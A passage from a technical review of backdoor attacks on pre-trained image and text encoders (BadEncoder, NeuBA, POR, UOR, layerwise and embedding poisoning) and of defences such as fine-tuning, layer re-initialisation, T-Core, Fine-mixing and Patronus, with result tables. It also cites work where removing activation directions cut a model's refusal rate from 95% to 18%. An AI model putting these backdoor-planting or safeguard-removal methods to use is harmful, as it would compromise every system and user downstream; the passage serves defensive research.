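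Tests designed to find backdoors did not help the buyer either. Neural Cleanse flagged none of three backdoored classifiers. Jia and colleagues also trained a detector on 200 clean and 200 backdoored encoders, but it was right 52% of the time on six new ones, which is close to chance.

### Training the encoder as well

Sha and colleagues repeated the attack against a buyer who trains the whole network. They adapted a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder to STL10. With the encoder frozen, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. After a single pass of full fine-tuning, the success rate fell to 12.7%, close to the 10.4% that Jia and colleagues measured for a clean encoder on the same task. The pass took 0.004 GPU hours, or about 14 seconds.

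This is a much better result than full fine-tuning gave on classifiers poisoned at low rates, which still assigned the target label to more than half of the triggered pictures even with a new head. Those classifiers had already learned the buyer's task, so fine-tuning had little left to change. A self-supervised encoder has never been trained to separate the buyer's classes, so fine-tuning probably changes its features more.

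The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, may also have helped. Sha and colleagues used Adam for the encoder, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even weights with tiny gradients move noticeably. For their other experiments they used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which barely moves such weights. No experiment separates the optimiser's effect from the new task's.

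One of their low attack success rates probably doesn't show that replacing the head works as a defense. For an encoder trained on STL10 and adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time with the encoder frozen, whereas Jia and colleagues reported 98.5% for the same pair of data sets. Sha and colleagues conclude that the attack is unstable. The two failed truck photographs suggest that it failed here because the new head misclassified the attacker's reference picture.

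Fine-tuning worked less well on networks that came with a classifier. In the transfer test, where the buyer replaced only the last layer before training the whole network, a BadNets backdoor still succeeded about a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning worked worst when the buyer kept the original task and head. A Blended backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier still succeeded 97.8% of the time after 100 training passes, even though the buyer had a clean copy of the entire training set.

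At a learning rate of 0.0001, backdoors in these complete classifiers survived 100 passes. At 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass, but clean accuracy fell. The alternating schedule that Sha and colleagues propose cut the Blended backdoor's success rate to 8.1% and largely preserved accuracy.

A high learning rate is a crude way to move the weights further from the supplier's. Wei and colleagues do this more deliberately in their defence.

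The learning rate needed to remove a backdoor depends on the amount of trusted data. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the schedule reduced the Blended backdoor's attack success to 4.4%, but with a tenth it left attack success at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed most backdoors with the smaller set, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Even the successful schedule did not completely remove a BadNets backdoor. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 7.3%, but two passes over data with a 10% poisoning rate raised it back to 93.5%. A network that had never had a backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar level.

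The rapid removal from encoders also depends on the attack not having been designed to survive fine-tuning. In the 2026 experiments by Jin and colleagues, full fine-tuning also disabled latent backdoors in CLIP and DINOv2, but not the backdoor designed to survive it. Unfreezing the encoder therefore works better than training only a head, but a supplier who expects it can design a backdoor to survive it.

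### Buyers who can train only the last layers

Zhang and colleagues consider buyers who don't have enough computer memory to fine-tune a whole encoder. These buyers' own labelled images may also be poisoned, and they have no other clean data.

Backdoor attacks succeeded more often when the attacker modified the encoder directly than when the attacker only added poisoned images to someone else's pre-training set. In tests without a defence, where the encoder was frozen and a new head was trained on clean data, two attacks of the first kind succeeded 80% to 99.6% of the time, and three of the second kind succeeded 6.5% to 58.5% of the time. A buyer with an honest supplier therefore faces weaker backdoors on average, though a 58.5% success rate is still serious.

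Poisoned images in the buyer's own training data can strengthen a weak backdoor in the encoder. One encoder's backdoor succeeded 36% of the time when the buyer trained a new classifier on clean images, but 87% of the time when a fifth of the buyer's target-class images carried the same trigger.

Zhang and colleagues tested existing defences for these buyers, and most failed because they were designed for cases where the whole network can be trained. When a whole network is trained on poisoned data, the pictures with the trigger often form a separate cluster in the features, which a detector can find. When the encoder is frozen, training changes the head but not the features it receives, so the poisoned pictures stay mixed with clean ones. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the best detector found 72% of the poisoned pictures. After the buyer deleted these and trained a new head, the attack still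 succeeded 76% of the time.

Another defence looks for pictures that the model learns unusually fast, on the theory that a trigger is easier to learn than real content. With a good frozen encoder, however, ordinary pictures are also easy to learn. On traffic signs, the 392 fastest-learned pictures included no poisoned ones. Making the model unlearn these clean pictures cut accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%, while attack success remained at 65%.

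Fine-tuning defences did no better when applied to the head alone. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced attack success on poisoned traffic signs from 95% to 21%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 82% to 22%.

### Choosing trusted pictures

Zhang and colleagues' defence, T-Core, looks for a small set of pictures that are very likely clean instead of trying to find all the poisoned ones. It first trains a head on all the buyer's data and records the outputs of several layers for every picture. Within each class, it keeps the pictures that belong to the largest cluster at every one of these layers, on the assumption that poisoned pictures are a minority of their class. It then ranks these by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer, and takes the top 1% of each class as seeds. In 212 of 225 test settings, the seeds contained no poisoned pictures.

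T-Core then enlarges the seed set. It trains the head on the given labels of the remaining pictures and, at the same time, on random wrong labels for the seeds. Clean pictures resemble the seeds, so the wrong labels interfere with learning their given labels, and some end up with a high loss. The head can still fit poisoned pictures through their trigger. The pictures with the highest loss are therefore probably clean, and T-Core adds them to the set. Zhang and colleagues found almost no poisoned pictures in the set when it had grown to 20% of the data.

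### Replacing channels instead of layers

T-Core uses these trusted pictures to select which of the encoder's channels to keep. Channels are the individual filters within each layer, so the method can replace parts of low layers without discarding whole layers.

T-Core first damages the encoder's performance on the buyer's task by adjusting only the normalisation parameters, which rescale each layer's outputs and make up less than 1% of the encoder. Then it learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel that restores performance on the trusted pictures. Channels that end up with high multipliers are useful for the clean task. It keeps about 90% of the channels at the supplier's values, re-initialises the rest, and trains those together with a new head.

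The table shows results for BadEncoder with an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy. In the first three columns of results, the buyer's data were known to be clean. The last column shows results for the complete method, which must select its own trusted pictures, although the data in this test were also clean.

| Buyer's task | New head only | Suspect channels removed, new head | Suspect channels re-initialised and trained, new head | Complete method |
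|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 98.5% / 76.6% | 0.01% / 64.5% | 0.9% / 76.3% | 4.3% / 55.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.6% / 80.8% | 1.1% / 63.7% | 0.4% / 90.1% | 3.9% / 90.9% |
| House numbers | 97.6% / 65.4% | 3.5% / 64.6% | 2.8% / 92.2% | 3.8% / 85.9% |

Removing about a tenth of the channels stopped the attack before the buyer trained anything inside the encoder. In the toy model, this acts on the part of the extractor that moves a triggered A from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0), which changes to the head cannot affect. Retraining the channels then recovered the lost accuracy, and on traffic signs and house numbers it gave much higher accuracy than training only the head. Some of that gain comes from training more of the network on the buyer's task.

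On STL10, accuracy was 76.3% when the buyer knew the pictures were clean, but 55.2% when T-Core had to find the clean ones itself. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, and Zhang and colleagues name small data sets as a limitation. A few hundred pictures from a source the buyer trusts may therefore help more than a sophisticated way of sorting doubtful ones, though the researchers did not compare the two.

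The complete method took about 18 minutes on CIFAR-10 and used at most 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory with a ResNet18. It also worked on a vision transformer, by treating each row of weights in a linear layer as a channel. On that network, it cut BadEncoder's success rate from 98.8% to 0.3%, and accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against an attacker who knows how it selects its seeds and designs a trigger that resembles the target class at several layers. The attack succeeded 5.7% of the time when the trigger could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, and 21.5% at 12 levels. At 16 levels it succeeded 92.5% of the time, because 38 poisoned pictures had got into the seed set.

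That attack targeted data selection. A supplier might instead target channel selection by making the backdoor depend on the same channels as the ordinary task. T-Core could then not remove the backdoor without losing accuracy. This is a realistic concern because Jin and colleagues think shared features explain why their backdoor survives fine-tuning.

### Copying the encoder into a new network

A buyer could train a new encoder to imitate the supplier's instead of repairing the original. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) start with a network of the same design but with random weights. They train it on a small clean set, less than 5% of the data, to give the same features as the supplier's encoder. The new network therefore learns the old encoder's behaviour only on pictures without the trigger. They report that this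 made two attacks much less successful.

The method also makes the new network match some intermediate layers, and gives more weight to layers whose outputs have higher mutual information with the final features. Mutual information, I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final features cannot decrease from one layer to the next, and conclude that useful knowledge is mostly in the last layers.

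The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to. In a network without randomness, every layer's output determines the final features, so its true mutual information with those features is the same at every layer. The measured increase must therefore reflect how easily the estimator can extract the information. The estimate may still be a sensible guide for copying, but it does not show where the backdoor is.

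Copying can also transfer a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier imitation method on an encoder attacked with DRUPE, which is related to BadEncoder but spreads out the triggered features. For house numbers, the attack still succeeded 50% to 58% of the time on the copied encoder, depending on which clean pictures the buyer used for copying. Some of this may be ordinary error, because even clean encoders often mistake triggered house numbers for the target digit. For STL10, the same method reduced attack success to about 5% or less, but lowered accuracy from 72% to between 54% and 61%.

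### Vision encoders in multimodal models

Models that answer questions about pictures often contain a vision encoder from another supplier. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design: a frozen vision encoder turns the picture into features, a trainable adapter converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The adapter and language model replace the classification head.

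Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, attacked the encoders of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP, and MiniGPT-4 uses an encoder called EVA. The trigger was faint noise over the whole picture. The attacker wanted the model to describe any picture with the trigger as if it were a chosen target picture, such as one of a cat on a rug. The attack counted as successful if the caption included the main subject of the target picture. It succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4.

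The attacker had changed only the encoder. The same backdoored CLIP worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training, so one compromised encoder can affect every model built on it. The language model's answers remained fluent and matched the false image features. In one example, a driving assistant shown a red light told the user to keep going because the features represented an open road.

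Controlling a whole description is harder for an attacker than controlling a class label. A classifier typically uses a few hundred features from the encoder, whereas models that generate descriptions use more than 40,000 numbers from it. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to these models, it succeeded only about 2% of the time with CLIP, although it had controlled CLIP classifiers almost perfectly. It succeeded 99% to 100% of the time with EVA, so the low rate for CLIP is weak evidence about encoders in general.

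They also tested whether their backdoor survives fine-tuning of the encoder. After three passes over 30,000 clean pictures, attack success in CLIP still averaged 94.2%. The average cosine similarity between triggered pictures and the target picture fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, compared with 0.29 in a clean encoder. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the distance to the target was 46% of its value in a clean encoder before fine-tuning and 54% after.

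This contrasts with the single pass that disabled BadEncoder. One likely reason is that Liu and Zhang chose trigger noise that already moved the clean encoder's features towards the target, so the backdoor required smaller changes to the weights and could use responses that the encoder already had. Clean training is unlikely to remove those responses. The networks and training tasks also differed, and a higher learning rate might have weakened the backdoor more. Still, a developer cannot count on a short round of training with CLIP unfrozen to remove such a backdoor.

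A clean vision encoder does not protect a multimodal model if its language model has a backdoor. *Under the Skin* (2026) considers a language model with a text-triggered backdoor, combined with an untouched, frozen vision encoder. An attacker can look for an image whose features imitate the text trigger and so activate the backdoor. Developers of multimodal models normally keep the supplier's language model because retraining it from random weights would be far too expensive. The upper part of the system is then a third-party component, and training a new adapter leaves it in place.

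### Comparing an encoder with others

Because developers often keep the encoder frozen, some recent defences examine its features each time the model is used. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the untrusted encoder with trusted ones, such as CLIP or DINOv2. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same pictures as similar to each other. If the untrusted encoder represents a picture of a dog as a truck while the trusted ones still represent it as a dog, the picture probably contains a trigger.

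They train a small network to assign a low score when the features z from the untrusted encoder fit the features r from the trusted ones. The ideal score is −log p(z | r), plus a term that depends only on r. They prove that, with this score, the average gap between mismatched and matched features is at least the mutual information between z and r, so a disagreement is easier to detect when the encoders have more in common. A second version of the network moves suspicious features back towards values that fit the trusted encoders, so the buyer's classifier can still give an answer.

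The proof covers mismatches made by pairing features from randomly chosen pictures, but an attacker can choose features that disagree as little as possible. Chen and colleagues report good results against more than ten attacks, but the defence also requires the trusted encoders to ignore the trigger. Running several encoders on every picture takes more computation. A buyer who trusts CLIP or DINOv2 could often build the classifier directly on that encoder, so the comparison is mainly useful when the untrusted encoder is better suited to the task.

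## Re-initialising the top layers of BERT-style text encoders

Buyers of text encoders usually train the whole network, not just a new head on frozen layers. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, consider retraining only the top layers impractical for text. Buyers who re-initialise the upper layers therefore normally fine-tune the whole network afterwards, as in FT-init. This can change the lower layers, but the usual learning rates are so low that the change may be very small.

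### How BERT feeds a classifier

BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding layer. In the standard version, twelve transformer layers then update these vectors. Each layer has an attention step that mixes information from other positions into each vector. BERT adds a special token at the start of every text, and that token's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. A small fully connected layer, the pooler, transforms this summary, and the buyer's new classifier computes its class scores from the result.

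The classifier receives only a 768-number summary of each text, however long the text is, so an attacker who controls those numbers controls the label. Each transformer layer passes on a separate vector for every token, so if a buyer also replaces several upper transformer layers, the new ones receive the vectors of the ordinary words as well as the summary.

### Triggers tied to fixed vectors

The latent backdoors in image networks required the attacker to know at least one of the buyer's classes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, a different team from the one behind T-Core, describe an attack called NeuBA that requires no knowledge of the buyer's task. The attacker continues the encoder's pre-training with an extra term in the loss:

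L = L_PT + L_BD.

L_PT is the ordinary pre-training loss on clean text, which preserves the encoder's usefulness. L_BD penalises the difference between the output vector of a text with trigger t and a fixed vector v_t that the attacker chose. After this training, the encoder maps any text containing t to roughly v_t.

The buyer then adds a classifier with random weights W and biases b, and fine-tunes the network on clean text. For a text with the trigger, the class scores are about Wv_t + b, regardless of the text's real content. The label therefore depends largely on the random starting weights, as with the toy trigger that sends every input to (0,0,10). Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger produced different labels with different random seeds.

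An attacker who wants a particular label therefore needs several triggers. Zhang and colleagues planted six, with target vectors far apart. If each trigger's label in a two-class task were an independent coin toss, all six would give the same label for only one buyer in 32.

They fine-tuned the backdoored BERT for three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), detecting offensive posts (OLID) and detecting spam (Enron). For each label, they recorded the success rate of the best trigger over five random seeds. The averages ranged from 91.9% to 100%, and accuracy on clean text was within half a point of an ordinary BERT's. The lowest average, for the label "not offensive", had a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Four seeds at 100% and one at about 60% would give these figures, so fine-tuning may occasionally leave a much weaker backdoor by chance.

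### Resetting the pooler of BERT and the last layer of VGG

Zhang and colleagues tried re-initialising BERT's pooler, its last transformer layer, and both together. They report results only for the pooler, which worked best. They ran the same attack on VGG-16, an image network, and report results for re-initialising its last layer.

They compared this with two other defences. Distillation trains the network to imitate the attention patterns of a teacher network that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data. Pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. Each cell of the table gives attack success for the task's two labels, in the order shown in the first column.

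| Network and labels | No defence | Layer re-initialised | Distillation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: positive / negative review | 100% / 93.0% | 58.0% / 7.2% | 100% / 99.7% | 8.7% / 12.5% |
| BERT: offensive / not offensive | 99.9% / 91.9% | 26.6% / 75.9% | 10.7% / 62.6% | 9.3% / 44.6% |
| BERT: spam / not spam | 99.2% / 92.5% | 26.7% / 1.9% | 100% / 98.6% | 2.1% / 2.0% |
| VGG: recyclable / organic waste | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 82.1% / 11.0% |
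| VGG: cat / dog | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 8.5% / 24.2% |
| VGG: "give way" / "keep right" sign | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97.8% | 80.0% / 100% | 0.6% / 42.0% |

Replacing the pooler lowered BERT's performance on clean text by at most half a point. Judging how much of the backdoor this removed requires knowing how often ordinary errors produce each label. Another attack in the same paper gives a rough estimate, because it barely worked on BERT. Its success rates were 13.0% and 6.3% on film reviews, 8.5% and 30.4% on offensive posts, and 1.8% and 1.1% on spam. By that standard, the new pooler removed the backdoor for "negative" and "not spam" but left a good part of it for the other four labels.

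These results are also better than a buyer should expect. Zhang and colleagues chose the pooler because it gave the lowest attack success, which a buyer cannot measure. The pruning results have a similar problem, since the researchers tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and used whichever share worked best for each data set.

They conclude that the backdoor lies mainly in the top layers of BERT but not of VGG. Their results support the claim about VGG, where re-initialising higher layers did not stop the attack and resetting more of them lowered accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues saw the same with their image classifier when they replaced only one layer. The conclusion about BERT is less secure. If the backdoor were mainly in the top layers, resetting both the pooler and the last transformer layer should have worked at least as well as resetting the pooler alone.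 It did not, though the difference may be due to random seeds.

Pruning was the best of the three defences overall, though it failed on recyclable waste and lowered accuracy on cats and dogs from 96.1% to 91.0%. It can remove neurons at any depth, which may explain why it worked on VGG and a new last layer did not.

### What the buyer's own text can erase

Because the buyer trains every layer, training on the trusted data may weaken the backdoor even without resetting any layers. If a trigger word occurs in the buyer's texts, it is trained like any other word. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers were much less effective when they appeared in the buyer's data, with average success below 20% on Enron.

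Shen and colleagues, who developed a similar attack called POR, found that a trigger's frequency mattered less than its relevance to the task. On average, an attacker had to insert fewer than two copies of "the" to change the label, even though the word occurred about 40,000 times in the training reviews, compared with about 8 copies of "great" and 15 of "bad". They suggest that training on product reviews changes how the network handles words that express a judgement but leaves neutral words largely alone. An attacker can avoid this effect by choosing rare or neutral triggers.

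Shen and colleagues found that some of their triggers were much less effective after fine-tuning on 128,000 examples, and that none worked after 512,000. Training for 25 passes over a smaller set did not have this effect. Few buyers have half a million labelled texts, and they found that most classification data sets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000.

### Why resetting the top layers failed against UOR

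*UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of attack more reliable by learning the target vectors during training. Its loss pulls together the output vectors of texts with the same trigger and pushes apart those of texts with different triggers. This spreads out the triggers' vectors, so the triggers reach more of the buyer's labels. In a task with ten topics and fifteen triggers, the best version reached seven labels with at least 90% success, while earlier attacks reached at most one.

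Du and colleagues tried re-initialising BERT's last transformer layer, its pooler, and both together, and found that none of these stopped the attack. They show the results only as a graph. They suggest that new upper layers change the output vector, and so may change the label each trigger produces, but that the link between the trigger and the output survives in the layers below.

The shared-features argument also applies to a new pooler, because its only input is the summary vector. A new transformer layer could in principle do better, because it also receives the vectors of the ordinary words. But transformer layers, like the blocks of ResNet18, add their result to their input. A new layer with small random weights therefore initially passes on most of the old summary vector, and fine-tuning on clean text does not train it to stop.

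Shen and colleagues' study of POR gives some direct evidence that such a link forms in the transformer layers. They swapped the embedding layers of a clean and a backdoored BERT and measured the cosine similarity of the outputs for triggered texts. The output matched the fully backdoored network's when only the transformer layers were backdoored (similarity 1.00), and the clean network's when only the embeddings were backdoored (0.97).

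When BERT split a trigger into two tokens, the first token attended to the second in the first three layers of the backdoored model. From the seventh layer to the twelfth, the summary position attended strongly to the first token, which it did not do in a clean BERT. A buyer who resets only the twelfth layer therefore keeps five of the six layers in which the summary position attends strongly to the trigger. This analysis rests on a few example sentences, but it suggests that a buyer would have to replace about half of the transformer layers to remove all six.

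POR's training forces only the summary vector to the fixed value and keeps the vectors of all other tokens close to those of a clean BERT. A buyer who built the classifier on the average of the word vectors might therefore avoid much of the backdoor's effect. None of these studies tests this, and an attacker who expected it could target the word vectors too, as Shen and colleagues do for tasks that label each word.

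### Two very different success rates for NeuBA

Du and colleagues also ran NeuBA for comparison, and it hardly worked. On SST-2 they report 11.9% on one measure and 7.0% on another, against 9.6% and 4.9% for a BERT without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had reported 100% and 93.0% for the two labels.

The two papers measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues find a trigger's label by giving the network the trigger alone, then report the best trigger for each label. Du and colleagues insert the trigger into real texts and take the label the network produces most often, because they found that a trigger on its own sometimes gets a different label. Du and colleagues' first measure averages success over all triggers, including weak ones. Their second averages the best trigger's success for each label across all labels, counting zero for a label that no trigger reaches.

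These differences can't explain the gap. The second measure is close to an average of Zhang and colleagues' two figures, and that average would be 96.5% rather than 7.0%. If a trigger gets the wrong label when tested alone, their method would also tend to underestimate its success.

Another team's results suggest that the networks themselves differ. In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) downloaded the backdoored BERT that NeuBA's creators had released and fine-tuned it on SST-2. For each of the six triggers, they recorded the success rate for the label it produced most reliably, and these rates averaged 100%.

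Du and colleagues instead rebuilt the attack with a software toolkit, and probably planted a weaker backdoor. They trained it for five passes, or 150,000 examples if they used the same 30,000 texts as for their own attack. Zhang and colleagues trained on 6.4 million examples (40,000 batches of 160). This difference matters because re-initialisation may look effective against a backdoor that was weak to begin with.

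### Backdoors in the first layers

NeuBA, POR and UOR all set a target for the encoder's final output but don't specify which layers should produce it. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, put the backdoor in the first layers. They reasoned that a loss computed only at the top mainly changes the upper layers, which are also the ones a buyer's fine-tuning changes most.

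Their attack takes the vector at the summary position after every transformer layer, not just the last, and applies the same linear classifier to each one. The loss adds up the results:

L = Σ_i [ L_P(F(Ĥ_i), target label) + L_FT(F(H_i), correct label) ].

H_i is the summary vector of a clean text after layer i, Ĥ_i is the summary vector of the same text with the trigger added, and F is the shared classifier. L_P and L_FT are ordinary classification losses. To lower the sum of these losses, even the first layer has to make triggered texts look like the target class.

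Unlike NeuBA, this attack has a fixed target label, so the attacker needs either the buyer's data or data for a similar task. The table shows the results after a buyer fine-tuned each network on SST-2, which the attacker had also used. The flip rate is the share of triggered texts from the other class that received the target label. RIPPLe is an earlier attack that adds a penalty meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

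| Backdoor | Flip rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 92.5% |
| BadNet | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| RIPPLe | 18.0% | 91.0% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 56.5% | 89.5% |

The buyer in this test used a learning rate of 0.0001, two to five times the usual rate for BERT. At 0.00002, a common setting, all three backdoors still worked. The two older ones fell below 50% at 0.00007. Layerwise poisoning therefore matters mainly against a buyer who raises the learning rate to erase a backdoor, as Sha and colleagues recommended for images.

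The advantage was smaller in other tests. When the attacker used SST-2 and the buyer used IMDB, a set of much longer film reviews, layerwise poisoning reached 15.0% and RIPPLe 11.5%, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. Ten copies of the trigger in each review raised the figures to 55.7% and 17.5%. On one spam data set, Lingspam, the older attacks did slightly better than layerwise poisoning when the attacker had the buyer's data.

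Li and colleagues then applied the classifier to the summary vector after each layer of the fine-tuned networks. The trigger changed the label in the lower layers, where the networks also classified clean texts correctly, and the effect faded only in the top few layers. In a second test, they replaced the trigger with a harmless rare token and measured how far the summary vector moved. It hardly moved in the lower layers of a clean model or one with the RIPPLe backdoor, but with layerwise poisoning it moved from the first layers onwards.

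They did not re-initialise any layers, but their probes suggest what would happen. Fine-tuning had already weakened the backdoor in the top few layers, so resetting those would discard the layers where it was weakest. The new layers would then learn from summary vectors in which a triggered positive review already resembles a negative one. They would also receive the vectors of the review's actual words, and might learn to use those instead. The result would depend largely on how many layers the buyer reset and how much text was available to retrain them.

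### Poisoning a single word's embedding

The embedding layer is the lowest place to put a backdoor in a text encoder. An attack by Yang and colleagues (2021) changes only the trigger word's vector, which in BERT-base is 768 of about 110 million parameters.

Fine-tuning cannot correct this vector if the trigger word never occurs in the trusted data. The loss on a text depends only on the embeddings of the tokens in it, so the gradient for every other token's embedding is exactly zero. Dormant neurons in image networks, by contrast, usually still activate slightly and so receive some gradient.

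Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, tested this attack on complete BERT classifiers, with a buyer who had only 64 clean examples. On SST-2, attack success was 100% before any defence, after fine-tuning, and after a version of pruning that set selected weights throughout the network to zero and retrained them.

The poisoned vector affects the label only through the layers above it, so resetting those layers may help. Du and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They planted this backdoor using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the network for other tasks. The attack succeeded 62.2% of the time on IMDB, which is also about film reviews, but only 1.5% of the time on Enron spam. The vector probably acts like an extremely negative word, which would affect a new sentiment classifier but not a spam filter. If so, new upper layers trained for the original task could well relearn the backdoor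 from ordinary negative words.

Layerwise poisoning carried over much better in the same comparison, with 98.3% success on both IMDB and Enron. Du and colleagues fine-tuned at a low learning rate of 0.00002, which probably explains most of the difference from the 15.0% that Li and colleagues found on IMDB.

A more direct remedy is to replace the suspicious embeddings. *Fine-mixing* assumes that the buyer can download the original BERT from a trusted source. It scores each word by the distance between its embedding and the original, divided by the logarithm of the word's frequency, because the embeddings of common words normally move further during training. In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and all other words below 0.1. The method resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words and a random selection of the other weights to their original values, then fine-tunes the network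 on the clean examples.

This reduced the embedding attack's success on SST-2 from 100% to 14.3%, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.6%. Training the original BERT on the 64 examples alone gave only 76.1% accuracy, so the supplier's network was worth repairing. Unlike random values, trusted ones let the buyer replace weights at every depth without the network having to relearn everything those weights did. But the method can't be used on an encoder that has no trusted original.

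### Defences for encoders with no trusted original

Zhu and colleagues designed a defence for whoever runs a model-sharing site, who has neither a clean original nor the buyers' labelled data. It continues the encoder's pre-training on clean text and adds a penalty on the size of the weights in chosen layers:

L = L_PT + Σ_i ‖W_i‖.

The penalty shrinks weights that are not needed to process clean text, and the pre-training loss preserves the useful ones. Weight decay slowly shrinks the third weight in the toy model in much the same way. With 20,000 unlabelled texts, the best NeuBA trigger's success on SST-2 fell from 100% to 12.3%, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.1%. Results were similar with only 1,000 texts. Both terms were necessary in tests on a third attack, BadPre. Continued pre-training alone left attack success at 95.5%, and the penalty alone cut accuracy to 82.6%.

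The main experiments did not test re-initialisation, but they did test pruning only the last transformer layer. After this pruning, the best NeuBA trigger still had a 100% attack success rate on SST-2, which is further evidence that a buyer has to change more than the top of the encoder.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these defences, does include re-initialisation as a comparison. Its own method searches for the trigger itself, because fine-tuning changes the network's features but not the words that activate the backdoor. It looks for words that move a text's output far from its normal position and make the outputs for different texts similar. In one backdoored BERT, the average cosine similarity between a text's output with and without the trigger was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean BERT. The similarity between the outputs for different texts with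 the same trigger was 0.99, compared with 0.65 in the clean BERT.

The defender can then filter out texts that contain the triggers, or retrain the network. One form of retraining adds the triggers to the buyer's own examples while keeping the correct labels. Another, which can be done before the buyer has a task, trains the encoder to give a text the same output with and without the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues tested re-initialising the last transformer layer, the pooler and combinations of the two, but they report one set of results and don't say which option it is for. The table shows attack success for three of their nine tasks.

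| Attack and task | No defence | Upper layers re-initialised | Trained on the triggers found | BERT without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA, film reviews | 75.9% | 39.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| NeuBA, offensive posts | 87.9% | 96.7% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| NeuBA, spam | 31.5% | 13.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| POR, film reviews | 99.6% | 99.5% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| POR, offensive posts | 100% | 99.9% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
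| POR, spam | 35.4% | 18.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The POR rows are for the stronger of its two versions. Re-initialisation roughly halved NeuBA's success on film reviews and spam, but did not help with offensive posts. Against POR it had almost no effect on two of the three tasks. The NeuBA rows broadly agree with the original test, in which a new pooler also worked worst on offensive posts.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain why re-initialisation weakens NeuBA more than POR. One possibility is that the two attacks fix the vector at different points. POR fixes it at the output of the transformer layers, so a new pooler receives the same input for every triggered text. If NeuBA fixes it after the pooler, the supplier's pooler may have helped make triggered texts identical, and a new one would preserve some of their differences.

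Training on the triggers the search found brought the attack success rate close to that of a clean BERT in all six rows, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The search detected at least 98.3% of the backdoored networks for every type of encoder and flagged none of 15 clean ones. A buyer who can run the search has little reason to rely on re-initialisation against this kind of attack.

But the search has to look for the right kind of trigger. A search over single tokens missed every POR backdoor whose trigger was a word that the encoder splits into several tokens, and a search over whole words missed those with single-token triggers, so a buyer would need to run both. Li and colleagues also trained backdoors that respond only when two words appear together. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows some 450 million pairs, too many to try one by one. Improving a candidate pair one word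 at a time also gives little guidance, because neither word has an effect alone. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on such pairs.

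## Upper-layer retraining in generative language models

A generative language model writes text one token at a time. Its output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses the next one from those with high scores. Buyers of image encoders and BERT can put a small classifier on top because they want a different output from the one the supplier trained the model to produce. A buyer of a generative model usually wants the same output, fluent text, so new upper layers have to relearn what the old ones did.

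A generative language model is a stack of transformer blocks, and abilities such as following instructions depend on many of them, including blocks well below the output layer. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give an example from Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 blocks. They removed four directions from the model's activations at block 17, and its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 18%. Removing equally large random components lowered the rate only to between 56% and 81%. Refusal therefore already depends on features halfway up the model. The blocks above have to turn those features into a refusal, and new upper blocks would have to relearn how to do this.

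### The cost of resetting a quarter of the blocks

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 blocks and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately.

| Part of one block | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries and output | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million |
| Attention: keys and values | 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million |
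| Feed-forward part | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million |
| Normalisation | 2 × 4,096 | 0.01 million |
| Whole block | | 218.1 million |

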